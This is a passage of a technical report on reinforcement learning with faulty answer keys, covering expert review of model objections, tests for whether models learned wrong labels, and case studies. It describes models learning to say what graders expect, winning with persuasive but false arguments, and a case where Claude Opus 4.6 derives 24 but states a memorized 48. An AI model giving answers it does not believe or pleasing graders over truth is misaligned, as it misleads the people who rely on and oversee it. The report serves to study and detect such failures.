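Each of these methods has gaps, so a trainer still has to decide what to do when a model contradicts its key and no automatic method can settle which is right. The main argument for siding with the key is control. Anyone can inspect a key, find out who wrote it and trace a bad answer back to it. A wrong key also stays the same until someone corrects it. If a model can replace its keys, its own errors become training targets, and each round of training makes them more consistent and harder to notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that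 unsupervised methods can fail without anyone noticing, since people most need them where no true labels exist to test them.

The opposing argument is that answer keys limit what training can teach, though students in weak-to-strong experiments do surpass their teachers. The more serious objection is that rewarding agreement with the labels teaches a model to say what its graders expect. A trainer then can't tell from a high agreement score whether the model has learned the subject or only what its graders expect, so being able to audit the labels is not enough to audit the model.

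The evidence supports neither always keeping the answer key nor always letting the model overrule it. On disputed MedCalc-Bench cases, physicians sided with the model far more often than with the original key, so letting the model overrule the key would have been a clear improvement. In the cybersecurity audit, letting the models' majority answer overrule the key would have replaced far more correct answers than wrong ones. This difference became clear only after someone other than the model checked the disputes.

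This favours a middle position, in which the model may argue against a key but someone else decides. Christiano and colleagues outline a version in which an AI critic points out how a person's answer might be wrong, and the person can then decline to judge. Losing many questions this way is acceptable as long as people are still confident about enough of the rest. They also suggest penalising an answer only when a person is sure that an alternative is better, and rechecking any label with an unusually large influence on what the model learns.

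For the star question, the model would object, the trainer would set the question aside, and a physicist who does not know which answer came from the key would decide which answer is correct. The model would not be penalized for its correct answer in the meantime.

If the model earns a reward whenever an expert upholds its objection to the key, it learns which objections experts accept rather than which are correct, and so becomes a human simulator again. It is safer to leave objections unrewarded, or to reward only those that a proof, a calculation or a later event confirms. A critic that argues for the key would also make it harder for the model to win with a persuasive but false argument.

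The procedure takes a lot of expert time. If a model objects to 5% of 100,000 keys and each objection takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews will take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. A trainer can reduce this by grouping similar objections and starting with active keys.

Some disputes will be too hard for any available reviewer to settle. If developers leave those questions out of training, the model learns nothing from them, but the reward also doesn't push it away from an answer that may be right.

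## Testing whether the model learned the truth or the key

Any audit will miss some wrong reference answers, and an ordinary test can't show whether the model has learned them. A test from the same source as the training data may reward the same mistakes, and a test with an entirely correct key can't distinguish a learned mistake from any other wrong answer. Questions whose keys are known to be wrong can show whether the model learned the truth or the key, because the two differ on those questions.

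### Scoring each answer twice

The trainer stores two answers for each of these questions, the original key and the corrected answer. The model answers every question before and after training, and the trainer counts how often the model gives each answer.

If the trainer holds questions with known wrong keys out of training, the model can start matching those keys only by learning something general, such as an annotator's rounding habit. To detect whether the model has memorized scattered errors, the trainer needs a second group of questions whose known wrong keys stay in the training set. Training on this group deliberately harms the model, so the group belongs in a small trial run and not in the training of the model that the developer will release.

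This kind of test predates RLVR. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller scored models on mislabelled test items against both the original and the corrected labels. Higher-capacity models matched the original labels more often than simpler models did, and the corrected labels less often.

A single test early in training can miss the damage done by wrong labels. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on additions, some of them with false sums, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473 (the true sum is 5485). By step 4,000, a model gave the true sum for nearly all the falsely labelled additions, although it had never seen those sums in training. After step 5,000, it began to get them wrong. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) found the same pattern in small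 neural networks. With 40% of the labels corrupted, the networks predicted the true label for 96% of the mislabelled examples after five passes through the data, but after 200 passes they reproduced nearly all the wrong labels.

Those models trained directly on the supplied labels, so every wrong label affected them. An inactive key has no such effect in RLVR, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment the questions with wrong keys only fell behind the others. The timing is still a good reason to repeat the test at several points in a run.

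The trainer should also identify the wrong keys before training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) points out that once a model has fitted a wrong label, it predicts that label with a small loss, so the usual warning signs disappear. The paper's audit can still separate wrong labels from right ones fairly well, but requires access to the trained model and its data.

### A worked example

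Suppose a trainer has 200 questions with known wrong keys. Before training, the model gives the key's wrong answer to 8 of them, and afterwards to 24. The rate has risen from 4% to 12%, or 8 percentage points. If the two rounds are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times0.96}{200}+\frac{0.12\times0.88}{200}}\approx0.027$$

or 2.7 points. The rise is three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 13 points. Because the questions are the same both times, the exact standard error depends on which answers changed. It is 1.9 points if all 8 original matches remain and 2.8 if none does. With only 50 questions, a rise from 2 to 6 would be the same 8 points, but the standard error would be 5.4.

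The rise alone doesn't show whether the model lost any knowledge. Two quite different outcomes are compatible with it:

| Answer given | Before | After, outcome A | After, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 120 | 140 | 104 |
| Key's wrong answer | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Another wrong answer | 72 | 36 | 72 |

In outcome A, the model improved overall but also learned some of the keys' mistakes. In outcome B, the number of true answers fell by exactly as much as the number of matches with wrong keys rose. The trainer should compare the answers question by question to see whether the new matches replaced true answers or other mistakes.

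The rise also doesn't prove that the wrong keys caused it. Training may have made the model finish more of its solutions, including those that contain a common slip. To test this, the trainer can train a second copy of the starting model, as a control, on the same questions with corrected keys. If the control ends with 14 matches, the wrong keys account for an estimated 10 of the 24. That is a difference of 5 points with a standard error of 2.9, which is too uncertain to settle whether the wrong keys contributed to the rise. The standard errors also don't include variation between training runs, so a trainer with enough compute should repeat both runs with other random seeds.

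### A frontier model with a memorized wrong answer

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a direct case of a model learning an error in the answer key. In one geometry problem, the area of a triangle is 24, but training had given a higher reward for 48. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly derived 24 and then stated 48, at one point writing "I keep writing 48 by accident". Its final answer was 48.

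Anthropic's researchers then examined the model's internal activity and traced the answer to a feature that promotes "48". The feature was already active while the model read the problem, before it had calculated anything. They also used a second tool to translate internal activity into words, and its output described a classic problem whose standard answer is 48. The evidence suggests that the model had memorized the key's answer but could still work out the correct one.

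Anthropic often saw this switching between two answers when a training label was wrong. It did not see such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. The case doesn't show how many wrong keys the model learned, but it shows why a trainer should read the reasoning as well as count final answers, since a count would record this response only as a match with the key.

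### A reward model that agrees with wrong labels

Land and Bikel used item response theory to find wrong labels, then looked for models that agreed with those labels unusually often. Most of the labels come from preference benchmarks, where a model has to pick the best of two or four responses. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. A reward model scores other models' responses, so its mistakes can pass into the models it helps train.

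Random choice would match between a quarter and a half of such labels, so 38% is within the range expected from chance and 78% is well above it. The method flags labels that strong models reject. This lowers agreement for models in general, but it can't explain why one reward model differs so much from the other five.

Land and Bikel consider two explanations. The first is accidental contamination, since Skywork trained the model on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same sources. The second is over-optimization for particular benchmarks, since published benchmarks can influence what synthetic training data developers make and which model version they choose. The models' answers fit either explanation, and Skywork has not released the training data for this version. A model may also share a benchmark's labelling habits for other reasons,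 so Land and Bikel treat high agreement as a reason to inspect, not as proof. Reward models showed no such effect on factual multiple-choice questions.

### Does accuracy fall when the labels are corrected?

A model that had memorized wrong labels should score lower once those labels were corrected. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) checked this on a test in which a model chooses the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. In one item, a news report mentions talks over "the past week", and the label for "week" was corrected from a seven-day period starting on Sunday to any period of seven days.

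Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered 4,917 public items, and an item went to review if at least six variants disputed its label. Three lexicographers independently reviewed these 363 items without knowing which sense was the old label. When at least two agreed on a sense, it became the label. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The table shows how many of the changed items each system got right under only one of the two labels, old or new. ConSeC and BEM are older systems built for this task.

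| System | Right only under the old label | Right only under the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 190 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 | 177 |
| ConSeC | 79 | 113 |
| BEM | 79 | 95 |

Accuracy rose for all four, and the corrected labels did not exist when the language models were trained. Philippov and colleagues conclude that the models were not simply repeating the published labels, though they call this evidence rather than proof.

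GPT-5.5's result is close to circular, because if it had memorized a wrong label, its variants would have agreed with that label and the item would never have reached a lexicographer. Claude Fable 5 is a better test because it came out after the items were selected for review. But frontier models agreed with one another much more than with the lexicographers, so they may have memorized the same labels. Any item whose wrong label they all memorized would still be among the 4,554 that nobody reviewed.

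SANDWiCH, another specialised system, did lose accuracy, falling from 86.1% to 85.2% when the labels were corrected. It matched roughly 44 more of the old labels than of the corrected ones. This is consistent with learned annotation habits, though the scores can't show where the habits came from.

The same study has stronger evidence that training labels had held the older systems back. The researchers used frontier models to relabel SemCor, the corpus used to train BEM, ConSeC and a third system, and retrained all three without other changes. The retrained systems gained several points on test sets that the researchers had not relabelled. Accuracy rose even against the original human labels of an older test, although the new training labels differed from the old ones on 21% of items.

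### What other measurements catch

Trainers know of few wrong keys, so they also need broader measurements. The most basic is accuracy on a corrected test set, plotted beside the training reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete test suites inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20. A gap like this shows that the model is earning reward for something other than correct answers.

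Reporting pass@k alongside pass@1 shows whether training has narrowed the range of problems a model can solve, as it did in Zhu and Kang's runs with wrong answer keys.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, has to be measured against corrected answers. Suppose a model is 90% confident on each of 1,000 questions and matches the key on 900, so that it appears perfectly calibrated. If the key is wrong on 50 questions, and the model matches it on 40 of those and gives the true answer on 5 of the other 10, only 865 of its answers (86.5%) are right.

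Results by subject can reveal damage that barely changes the average. A fall of 20 points in a subject that supplies 5% of the questions lowers the average by one point. Wrong keys can affect subjects differently. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, the Qwen models that tolerated wrong keys well in mathematics and science deteriorated on graph problems when half the keys were wrong.

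Gupta and Joshi's survey ends with a reporting protocol for studies of faulty rewards. It has no item for calibration, and it advises against relying on entropy as a sign of healthy training. These are the items most relevant to wrong keys, with the problem that each can reveal:

| Item to report | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Reward from a trusted check beside the training reward | Reward that rises without better answers |
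| Best and final versions of the model | Damage late in the run |
| pass@k with pass@1 | A narrower range of solvable problems |
| Several seeds, and more than one model family | Results due to chance or to one model's habits |
| Comparison runs that reward at random or for format alone | Gains that don't depend on the keys |
| Benchmarks newer than the model, and a contamination probe | Answers recalled from training data |
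| Results for each problem and category | Losses that an average conceals |
| Audited answer keys | Right answers counted as errors |

### When the corrected answers are wrong

The test assumes that the "wrong" keys really are wrong, but some of those in *Spurious Rewards* were correct. In the worked example, suppose 20 of the 200 keys are correct, and the model solves 4 of those 20 questions before training and 16 afterwards. Then 12 of the 16 additional matches are real progress. An expert can guard against this by rechecking the 24 questions on which the model matched the key after training.

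Corrections can also contain a model's mistakes. If the tested model shares a misconception with the model that corrected the keys, the test scores the misconception as correct. Human judges reduce this risk. In one of Philippov and colleagues' items, three frontier models chose the same sense of "negotiation", but all three lexicographers chose a different one. Human judges can correct only the items they see, so they also need to review a random sample of undisputed items.

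### Where agreement with a wrong key comes from

A model can match a wrong key because the key was in its earlier training data, because it already makes the same mistake as the key's author, or because it was rewarded for matching the key. Measuring agreement with the wrong keys before the rewarded training shows how much was already there, and comparing with the control run shows how much the wrong keys added.

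To test for contamination, a trainer can try to get the model to reproduce material it may have memorized. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each SWE-bench Verified task and up to 15 turns to draw them out of another model. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of both the task description and the original fix. A probe like this can confirm contamination, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out.

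Rewording the question is a check that takes less work. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell when the wording changed, most sharply in the subjects with the most contamination. Rewording works less well if the model has absorbed the material without memorizing its exact wording, and the paper recommends new questions for that case.

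Changing the numbers in a problem can show whether a model memorized a wrong answer or learned a wrong rule. Suppose a trainer alters the triangle problem so that the true area is 30. A model that memorized the old key might still answer 48, while one that learned to double the area would answer 60. If the model answers 30, the error was probably confined to the original question.
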